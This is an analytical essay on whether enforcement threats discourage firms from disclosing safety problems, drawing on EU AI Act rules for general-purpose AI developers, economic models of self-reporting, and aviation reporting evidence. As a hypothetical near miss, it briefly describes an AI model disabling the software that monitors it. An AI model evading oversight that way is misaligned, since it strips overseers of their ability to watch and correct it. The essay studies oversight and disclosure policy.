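# Does the threat of enforcement stop firms from disclosing safety problems? Evidence from four industries and from AI developers' dealings with the EU AI Office

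## What is the claim that enforcement silences firms?

Regulators of hazardous industries get much of what they know about safety from the firms they supervise. An airline learns of its own maintenance errors before any inspector does, and an AI developer sees how a new model behaves in testing before anyone outside the company. Most of these regulators can also punish firms by fining them, ordering changes or taking a product off the market. A common argument, in fields from aviation to medicine and now in AI, is that this power leads firms to disclose less because they expect to be punished for what they reveal.

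In testable form, the claim is that greater enforcement exposure, all else equal, reduces a firm's candid safety disclosure to its regulator. Enforcement exposure means the expected cost to a firm of the official sanctions that could follow from what a regulator learns. If a report raises the chance of a €300 million fine by one percentage point, it adds €3 million to the firm's exposure. Candid safety disclosure means telling an authority about hazards, failures or doubts in useful detail, beyond what the law requires. A suppression effect is a fall in such disclosure caused by enforcement exposure.

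The claim is about what firms disclose "beyond the minimum". A firm can answer every compulsory question accurately and on time and still not mention that two of its engineers think the main safety test measures the wrong thing. A regulator that only counted reports would miss the omission. The count might even rise, because laws that make candour risky usually also make it risky to ignore a compulsory question.

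How much harm a suppression effect would do depends on what the regulator can find out on its own. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is not well placed to find safety problems without firms' help. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties on AI developers rely on the developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. An office like that loses a lot if firms stop volunteering information. But a regulator that gives up its fines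 to encourage disclosure also loses some deterrence, and it gains nothing in return if the firms were keeping quiet for another reason.

### What a firm might fear, and what it might report

Suppose an AI developer is running a new model internally, and the model disables the software that monitors it. Staff notice within the hour. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The company's managers now have to decide whether to tell the regulator, and they see several risks in doing so.

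The regulator might fine the company or restrict the model. A customer or shareholder might sue and use the report as evidence. A journalist might obtain the report, and clients might leave. Inside the company, the manager who approved the set-up might lose her job, or the engineer who wrote the incident memo might be blamed for it. People often call all of this "fear of enforcement", but only the regulator's fine or order counts as enforcement exposure as defined above. If the company's lawyers are worried about a lawsuit, a regulator's promise not to impose fines will not change their advice. Some of the evidence from aviation and medicine concerns pilots, doctors and nurses who could lose their licences or jobs, and we may learn little from it about how a corporation weighs a fine.

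It also matters who reports. An employee may go to the authorities because the firm has not. The AI Office has a tool through which people who work with AI providers can securely report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such reports can rise while reports by firms fall, so a study that adds them together could miss a suppression effect entirely. Separately, information that employees report to their own employer can get lost between the worker and the manager, before the firm has to decide whether to tell the regulator.

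Where the law requires a report, silence is an offence, so enforcement gives a firm a reason to report a problem as well as a reason to hide it. The strength of the reason to report depends on the detection probability, the chance that the regulator learns of a problem without the firm's report. When reporting is voluntary, there is no penalty for silence to offset the risk of reporting. Researchers who study compulsory systems usually look for underreporting, the gap between the events that occurred and the events that firms reported. Fear of enforcement is one possible cause of that gap, but poor records and confusing forms also produce it.

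The last distinction is between reporting a violation and reporting a hazard that breaks no rule. (The term "self-reporting" covers a firm's own reports of violations and of incidents.) A firm that reports its own violation gives the regulator evidence for a case against it, whereas a report of a hazard that breaks no rule gives the regulator nothing to punish directly, so fear of sanctions would presumably deter it less. The two are hard to separate in AI, because EU law requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Under a duty that broad, a frank account of an unsolved hazard could later serve as evidence that the developer had mitigated too little.

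### Immunity, privilege and confidentiality

Lawmakers who accept the claim have several ways to make reporting safer, and each guards against a different danger.

Immunity is a promise or rule that a reported matter will bring less punishment or none. Under the EU's cartel rules, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward with the evidence can escape the whole fine, but its customers can still sue it.

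Privilege keeps a document from being used as evidence. Under a Texas statute, for example, a company that voluntarily audits its environmental compliance can keep the audit report out of civil and administrative proceedings. The state can still prove a violation with other evidence.

Confidentiality limits who else may see what the regulator has received. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute online edition) applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to the information developers supply under it, including trade secrets. Those rules protect a developer against rivals and, to a large extent, the press, but not against the Commission, which imposes the fines.

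The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives AI developers a further reassurance, though a weaker one than any of these. Its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording does not stop the Commission from investigating what the report describes. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this reassurance to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

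### The EU AI Office and its powers

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It puts the AI Office in charge of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers, the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market, must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, have heavier duties. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue at the same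 time that its model should not be in the category.

Article 55 gives providers in this category four further duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

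The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can show compliance with the Act by signing and following the Code, or by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Christoph noted in May 2026 that Meta had not signed. He also gave a practical reason to sign, which is that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

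Signatories to the safety chapter promise to write a framework describing how they manage systemic risk, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must also give the Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes its safeguards and their limitations, and outlines how it intends to improve the model over the next six months. Only national security law justifies redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information.

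The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from the moment the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer must submit an initial report within two days if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Within 60 days of the incident's resolution, it must submit a final report analysing the root cause and any safeguards that failed. The Commission issued a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

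The Code treats near misses more loosely, with no deadline and no separate form. A developer must update its Model Report after a near miss only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A serious-incident report should also include any pattern of near misses that plausibly bears on the incident. In the example of the model that disabled its monitor, then, whether the developer had to report the episode would depend largely on its own judgement of how serious it was. A suppression effect, if there is one, would be hardest to detect in decisions of this sort.

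The Code also asks signatories to assess their own conduct at least once a year and to record any departures from their framework, with reasons. This record is useful for safety, but it could count against the signatory in an investigation. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission may demand a provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, with no exception for internal safety reviews. Each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

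If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An evasive reply may therefore lead to a closer inspection. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept a provider's own commitments, make them binding and close the matter. For a company whose revenue depends on one or two leading models, a withdrawal could easily cost more than a fine.

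The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, and Christoph put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The same 3% ceiling applies to companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. Christoph gave a ceiling of 1% for these offences, but the official text contains no such tier. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, likewise said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal or a misleading answer is "finable on its own".

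When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. Article 101 has no explicit discount for a company that reports its own violation, so a developer that comes forward has to trust the Commission to take its candour into account.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026. The AI Office promised to treat signatories who fell short of the Code during that first year as acting in good faith. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.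 Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, and calls the approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". For many companies, the risk of enforcement therefore rose sharply on a known date while their duties stayed much the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models by agreement with their developers. UK AISI cannot fine developers, and a developer can decline to share something with either body without breaking the law. A developer that refuses a formal request from the AI Office, however, risks a fine for the refusal alone.

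## What would theory predict, and how can silence be measured?

Economists have modelled when violators report themselves since the early 1990s, mostly with polluters in mind. The standard reference, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), examines when a rule-breaker would accept a smaller, certain penalty rather than risk a larger one. The model needs only small changes to fit a firm that has just discovered its own violation.

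### Reporting a violation

Let F be the fine if the regulator discovers the violation without the firm's help, and let p be the detection probability. A firm that reports still owes a share of the fine, d. Once the violation comes to light, by either route, the firm also bears other costs C, such as lawsuits and lost customers. (Kaplow and Shavell leave these out.)

Reporting costs dF + C for certain. Silence costs F + C if the regulator finds out and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost of silence is p(F + C). A firm that cares only about average cost will report if

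dF + C < p(F + C).

Suppose that the fine is €10 million, that a quarter of it remains due after a report, and that the other costs are €1 million. Reporting then costs €3.5 million. If the detection probability is 0.1, silence costs €1.1 million on average and the firm keeps quiet. At 0.4, silence costs €4.4 million and the firm reports. The two options cost the same at 3.5/11, or about 0.32. Other discounts move this threshold a long way:

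| Share of the fine still due (d) | Cost of reporting | Detection probability above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | €11 million | never |
| 0.25 | €3.5 million | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | €2 million | 0.18 |
| 0 (full immunity) | €1 million | 0.09 |

Without a discount, even a firm certain of discovery gains nothing by coming forward. The AI Act promises no explicit discount, so a developer in the EU has to guess d. But the Act also penalises silence about a serious incident. If concealment carried a second fine of €10 million, a firm would report even without a discount once the detection probability passed 11/21, or about 0.52.

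Even if the regulator grants full immunity, the threshold stays above zero because customers can still sue. A firm with a 5% chance of discovery would still stay silent.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule for setting the discount, those who confess should face a penalty equal to, or slightly below, the full penalty multiplied by p, the probability of detection. Violators then report. Anyone contemplating a violation faces the same expected cost as before, so deterrence doesn't suffer, and the regulator doesn't have to look for those who have confessed. At a detection probability of 10%, the discount would be 90%. With the €1 million of other costs in the example, it would have to be 99%. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small to bring people forward.

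A regulator that goes beyond this point gains reports but weakens deterrence. Under full immunity, a firm with a detection probability of 0.4 knows that it can commit the violation, confess and lose €1 million, instead of the €4.4 million it would otherwise expect to lose. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* analyses this kind of trade-off for pollution disclosures that are useful to the public in their own right.

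### When a bigger fine silences a firm

More inspections raise p, which increases the cost of silence without changing the cost of reporting. Bigger fines increase both, because each extra euro adds d to the cost of reporting and p to the average cost of silence. A bigger fine therefore strengthens the case for reporting if p is larger than d and the case for silence if p is smaller, though a firm in the second position wasn't going to report anyway.

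So in this simple model, a higher fine never stops a firm from disclosing a problem it would otherwise have disclosed. Enforcement can suppress disclosure only if the firm has a reason to disclose, or a way to respond to the threat, that the model leaves out.

Firms also have other reasons to report, since a regulator may offer useful advice or treat a candid firm more kindly in later dealings. Suppose this is worth €2 million to a firm with a detection probability of 0.1 and d at 0.25. If the fine is €5 million, reporting has a net cost of €0.25 million and silence an average cost of €0.6 million, so the firm reports. If the fine doubles, reporting costs €1.5 million and silence €1.1 million, so the firm keeps quiet. This is a true suppression effect, but it depends on poor detection and a small discount, and it would disappear if the regulator improved either enough.

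Firms can also spend money on hiding violations. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that a violator who confesses has no need for this spending, and counted the saving as an advantage of self-reporting schemes. But the option to hide can also discourage disclosure when fines rise. For example, a firm might be able to cut its detection probability from 0.4 to 0.1 by spending €2 million on concealment. With a fine of €5 million, reporting is its cheapest option, at €2.25 million. With a fine of €10 million, reporting costs €3.5 million and hiding costs €3.1 million in total, so the firm hides.

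In the survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Heyes (2000) describes some ways a polluter might do this. It can add clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one, or buy surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. In his earlier model, more frequent inspections led firms to invest more in being hard to inspect, while more thorough inspections led them to invest less.

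In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) found that lower fines for non-compliance can increase compliance in a model where firms must report on themselves and the regulator has enforcement power over violators. The intuition is that an admission is then more useful to the regulator than the fine, because the regulator can act on it.

Firms also differ in how likely the regulator is to catch them. Suppose five firms have detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Under the terms of the original example, with three-quarters of the fine waived, only the last two report. In *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, Innes (2000) concluded that even the best scheme draws reports only from violators at high enough risk of being caught. This is discouraging for a regulator that wants information, because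 the firms that come forward are the ones it was most likely to find on its own.

A regulator also has to keep inspecting after reports start to arrive. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) concludes that self-policing reduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) inspection costs but does not eliminate them, because the deterrent has to remain credible. In Arun Malik's 1993 model, which Heyes summarises, a regulator with imperfect monitoring equipment needs to audit firms less often when they must self-report, but to punish them more often. A rise in penalties after self-reporting becomes mandatory therefore does not prove that the regulator has become harsher.

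### Hazards that break no rule

A developer might discover a weakness in its main safety test when no rule required a better one. It would not be fined for staying silent, but reporting the weakness might prompt an investigation, which might uncover a violation that investigators would otherwise have missed.

Call the added chance of a fine q, and the benefit of reporting B. The firm reports if

B > qF + C.

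With q at 0.05, a €10 million fine and €0.2 million of other costs, the firm will disclose only if it gains more than €0.7 million by doing so. If the fine rises to €100 million, the firm needs a benefit of more than €5.2 million. A larger fine discourages disclosure here because it doesn't also raise the expected penalty for silence. Any suppression effect should therefore be strongest for voluntary reports of this kind. For a company the size of Alphabet, whose maximum fine under the AI Act exceeds €9 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand added chance of the maximum raises the expected fine by more than €9 million.

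Inspections can still encourage disclosure indirectly. A regulator that already examines a firm closely would find most violations anyway, so a voluntary report adds little to the firm's risk.

A discount for self-reported violations helps this firm much less, because it has no violation to report. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a suggestion from workshop participants that safe harbours (rules that protect those who meet certain conditions) could encourage developers to disclose risks early enough for others to act. By the arithmetic above, such a rule would need to cover whatever the regulator finds when it follows up the report. But that would give a firm with a serious violation a reason to report a trivial related hazard and claim the protection.

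The AI Act imposes a broad duty to mitigate systemic risks, and silence about a hazard could itself later count as a breach of that duty. A developer in the EU therefore can't be sure which of the two calculations applies.

### Choosing not to look

Everything so far assumes that the firm knows about the problem, but it may prefer not to find out. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of a smokestack with a scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from the exhaust. If testing the scrubber makes the regulator much more likely to hear of a fault, the firm may leave it untested, even if it could repair the fault cheaply.

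Two of the same economists, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), had worked out the theory of this strategic ignorance in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. They start from the observation that an investigation creates evidence, because staff write memos that a regulator can demand or an unhappy employee may pass on. In their numerical example, the chance of detection is 15% if the firm has not investigated and 30% if it has.

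We can apply those figures to the €10 million example, assuming an even chance of a flaw that the firm cannot afford to fix. If the firm doesn't look for the flaw, its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.15 × €11 million, or €825,000. If it looks and says nothing about what it finds, the cost doubles to €1.65 million, excluding the auditors' fees. Reporting the flaw would cost slightly more than silence, so not looking is the cheapest choice.

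The result reverses if the flaw is cheap to fix. If the firm could fix it for €500,000 and so escape the fine, investigating would have an expected cost of €250,000 plus the audit, and the firm would investigate as long as the audit cost less than €575,000. The incentive to stay ignorant should therefore be strongest for problems with no known remedy, of which AI safety has many.

Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that ordinary fines can't solve this. A regulator that wants informed firms to make the right repairs should set the fine so that its expected value, at the 30% detection rate, equals the harm. An uninformed firm faces the same fine at the 15% rate, so its expected fine is only half the harm, and it saves too little by finding and fixing the problem. An investigation may also turn up problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they cause. The firm would leave those unfixed, so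 finding them would only raise its chance of a fine.

Their solution is to fine firms more if they did not investigate. Regulators can rarely observe this directly, so they proposed inferring it from the evidence. Suppose that 70% of detections at firms that investigated involve a revealing internal document, against 20% at firms that did not. A fine of one and a third times the harm with such a document, and eight times the harm without one, gives both kinds of firm an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article has "one-third", but the sums only work with one and a third.) An incriminating memo would thus lower the fine, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more if it knew about a harm and left it unfixed.

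Real cases have given firms some grounds to worry about disclosing violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico recount how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilt beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about.

The same concern applies to AI developers' internal documents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer, and cites Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, the American case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. These are litigation risks, so they belong in C. The paper still favours compulsory documentation, arguing that outside scrutiny of the documents gives developers a reason to manage risks well. A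 duty to test also means that developers can't avoid looking for problems altogether, although they can still decide how hard to look.

A rival explanation is that firms investigate too little because their liability is limited. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) analyses firms that cannot pay for all the damage they might cause. Those that think their product is riskier check more before launch, but still less than would be best for society, because part of the damage would fall on other people. Evidence that a developer tests its models too little could therefore mean either that it fears sanctions or that it has too little to fear from them.

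### Why the number of reports can mislead

A regulator usually sees only the reports, and their number is the product of three things:

reports = events × share noticed × share reported.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 safety events a year. Firms notice 50% of them and report 20% of those, so the regulator receives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 reports. A reform then promises immunity and pays for better monitoring. Events fall to 900, and firms now notice 60% of them and report 40% of those, so the regulator receives 900 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 216 reports. Reports have more than doubled even though the industry has become safer.

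The same 216 reports could have come from 1,800 events if firms noticed 60% of them and reported a fifth of those they noticed. In that case, the industry would have become much more dangerous and no more candid. The count alone is not enough to tell which of the two cases occurred.

A fall in reports after tougher enforcement is equally hard to interpret. If fines go up and reports fall from 100 to 70, supporters and opponents of the fines could both cite the drop. The fines may have prevented events, cutting them from 1,000 to 700 while the share reported stayed at 10%. Or they may have silenced people, cutting the share reported from 20% to 14% while the number of events stayed at 500.

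A count of reports also gives each one the same weight. A firm can file more reports with less in each, or report missing paperwork and omit leaks. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that firms might deliberately disclose their lesser harms, hoping that the regulator would look less hard for the serious ones.

### How researchers look for silence

To isolate the share of events that firms report, researchers need either a change in enforcement exposure that doesn't affect events or monitoring, or a separate measure of the events. They have tried several approaches, all imperfect.

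Researchers can start with changes in the law. If some US states grant immunity to firms that audit themselves and others do not, a researcher can compare the trends in the two groups. If reports rise from 100 to 150 in the states with immunity and from 100 to 130 in the others, the estimated effect is 20 reports, assuming both groups would have followed the same path without the reform. But legislators often act after an accident, when firms are already more alert, and a new law may come with training and simpler forms that raise the share of problems firms notice. Immunity may also change how carefully firms behave. The start of the AI Office's fining powers in August 2026 is even harder to study, because it applied to every developer in the EU market at once and left no obvious comparison group.

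The timing of inspections offers more variation, since inspectors visit different firms in different months. A researcher can check whether a firm reports more or fewer of its own violations after a visit. But inspectors choose where to go. If they pick firms that they suspect, those firms will have more to report, whatever effect the visit has. If they come after a bad accident, reports may drop afterwards because an unusually bad spell has ended. A visit can also teach managers to recognise problems, so reports may rise because managers notice more of them. Random inspections would remove the first two difficulties but not the third.

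An independent count of events measures underreporting more directly. Researchers can compare a company's injury log with hospital records or insurance claims to see how many injuries the log missed. They can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many injuries appear on neither. Suppose a firm's log has 200 injuries, hospital records have 300, and 60 appear on both. The log then includes 60 of the hospital's 300, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all injuries, the total is about 1,000.

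That estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to appear on the other, but severe injuries tend to appear on both. If this raised the overlap to 100, the estimated total would drop to 600, and the log would look more complete than it was. The lists may also use different definitions, so that some of the "missing" injuries were never reportable. Official compliance records are a poor substitute for a second count. Heyes notes that agencies usually class a polluter as compliant until the agency has shown otherwise, and cites a 1979 US government estimate that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Even with two good lists, a researcher can attribute the gap between them to enforcement only by showing that it widens as exposure to enforcement grows.

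Researchers can survey managers, doctors or workers about why they stayed silent, but some respondents have an interest in the answer. Companies that want immunity from fines, for example, have a reason to say that fines keep them quiet. Pfaff and Sanchirico were more hopeful about asking firms how investigation affects detection, because each firm knows that its answer is one among many and may never affect its own treatment. Their argument is weaker where an industry lobbies as a group. Respondents may also blame the regulator when they are really afraid of their boss, and a survey of firms that have already disclosed something can't show what deterred the others.

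The remaining approach compares the severity of the violations firms report with that of the violations inspectors find. Pfaff and colleagues used it on American polluters, measuring severity by the fine before any discount. If firms report mostly minor violations while inspectors find serious ones, firms may be disclosing selectively. But inspectors may also concentrate on the worst plants, and internal audits may be better at catching missing paperwork than hidden leaks. A scheme's rules can also bias the comparison. The EPA's 1995 policy gave no discount for violations that had caused or might cause "serious harm", so the violations in the scheme would have looked mild even if every firm had reported everything that qualified.

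## Did protection from punishment raise safety reporting in aviation?

Aviation regulators depend on pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash. Several countries have changed how they treat people who report them. Denmark is the best place to start because reporting there fell and then rose.

### Denmark before and after 2001

In the 1990s, Danish pilots could report problems on a flight to the civil aviation authority, but the law did not require them to. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the press could obtain these reports, and prosecutors could charge a pilot who had broken a rule.

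In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal the reports' contents. Christensen (2007), a director at the authority, described the consequences in *Learning from Incidents*. Aircraft operators complained, the accident investigation bureau stopped sharing supplementary information, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

The Danish parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to make reporting compulsory, confidential and free of penalty. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for what they report, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report is punishable by a fine, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller whose report shows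 a lack of skill, or take them off duty, but not as a punishment.

Over the next two years, reports about flights rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69% of them on flights and 24% on air traffic control. The increase lasted, with reports averaging about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

The 75% rise after the new law may mostly have reversed the earlier fall caused by the loss of confidentiality. If flight reports halved after 1997, as reports in general did, and stayed at that level until the reform, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of their 1996 level.

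In Danish air traffic control, reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, roughly tripled in the first year of the new system. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives 15 for the year before and 40 to 50 for the first year. Its figures come from Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. It also gives 15 as the total number of reports in the year before, compared with 980 in the first year. This comparison is less fair, because most of the 980 must have been about other things, such as technical faults and small departures from procedure, many of which controllers had not previously had to report.

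The number of real losses of separation is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers were almost certainly reporting a larger share of them. But immunity wasn't their only reason to report more. Naviair also set up a new investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers file electronically, briefed them on the law and told each reporter what the investigators had concluded.

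Danish data on runway incursions show how regulators can use the extra reports. Early reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft had nearly strayed onto a runway without permission, and the authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for such incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The total number of reports stayed high over those years, so the later fall probably reflects safer flying rather than less reporting.

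### Publicity, compulsion and immunity

The Danish reform changed three things at once, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. The fall in reporting in 1998 is better evidence about publicity, because more people could read the reports while the penalties for pilots had not changed. Some pilots may have feared sanctions if a prosecutor read about them in a newspaper, but others may simply have disliked the exposure. The operators' complaints suggest that companies disliked it too.

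Mandatory reporting gave controllers a reason to report that did not depend on trust. Pilots and controllers often witness the same event, and under the new law both must report it, so each has to expect a report from the other. According to SKYbrary, a controller who causes a dangerous situation that a pilot reports is protected only if the controller reports it too. In the terms of the economic models, the reform raised the probability of detection and the penalty for silence while removing almost all of the penalty for confessing, so a controller who cared only about avoiding trouble would have started reporting.

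Evidence on the effect of punishment by itself comes from the Netherlands. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, and quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic control provider as saying that the provider was still suffering from the effects.

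According to an editorial in Flight International, Erik Merckx of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had not seen a similar fall across Europe. That makes the prosecution a more likely cause than a general trend, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new and might have missed one. The Dutch case is probably the clearest example in aviation of the threat of punishment suppressing reports. It also shows that people may fear being tried even if they receive no penalty in the end. But the threat came from criminal prosecutors, over whom an aviation regulator has little control.

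Houtman (2009), in *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, studied the Dutch experience more broadly through 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. He concluded that tougher use of criminal law had made people in some parts of aviation less willing to report. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to air traffic control, and he began the study because prosecutions worried him, so his interpretation isn't neutral.

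In one of his interviews, a 28-year-old pilot said that she would answer police questions honestly after an accident, and was appalled to learn that her answers could get her arrested. People can't be deterred by a risk they don't know about, so a well-publicised prosecution may reduce reporting partly by making them aware of a risk that already existed.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

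The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but few people used it. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) attributed their reluctance partly to an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew that scheme's immunity after about a year, and reports dropped so far that it abandoned the scheme.

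The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead, because it recognised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA staff read each report, telephone the reporter if they need more detail, and remove anything that could identify the people involved. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which is also the reporter's proof of filing.

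Reports increased about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA as their recipient. This is better evidence that an independent recipient encourages reporting than that immunity does, although Eisenbraun treated it as apparent confirmation that immunity was vital. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline under its own programme the year before, so the larger change was in who received the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations, most of which had opposed the FAA's programme, also agreed to recommend NASA's to their members.

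ASRS protects reporters in two ways, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) keeps separate. The first is a ban on using the reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement. The ban doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names still attached. The second protection applies if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller's recording. It can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

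- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the point at which they knew or should have known about it.

The immunity was much broader until 1979, when one report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who hadn't filed anything. FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond told Congress that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also played down the risk of losing reports, saying that six in 10 reports of human error came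 from someone other than the person who had erred.

Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. John Winant, who chaired the reporting system's advisory subcommittee, credited immunity with most of the system's success. But Winant was also president of a business aviation association, and much of the evidence in the debate came from groups whose members benefited from the waiver. Bond had an interest too, because he ran the agency whose cases the waiver had blocked.

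Bond wanted to abolish the waiver but settled for narrowing it to the person who reports. If broad immunity had been essential, reports should have fallen sharply afterwards. Instead, reports to ASRS rose from a little over 5,000 a year before the change to generally more than 10,000 a month by April 2026. This shows that a reporting system can attract many reports with fairly limited immunity, but not that immunity is unimportant, because air traffic has grown since 1979, filing has become easier and other programmes now feed into the system.

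### When the employer is the threat

Neither part of the ASRS bargain binds a pilot's employer. Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), which many American airlines run with their unions and the FAA, are meant to cover employers too. A committee with one member from each party reviews an employee's report. If the committee accepts it, the FAA forgoes fines and suspensions, and the airline agrees to limit its own discipline.

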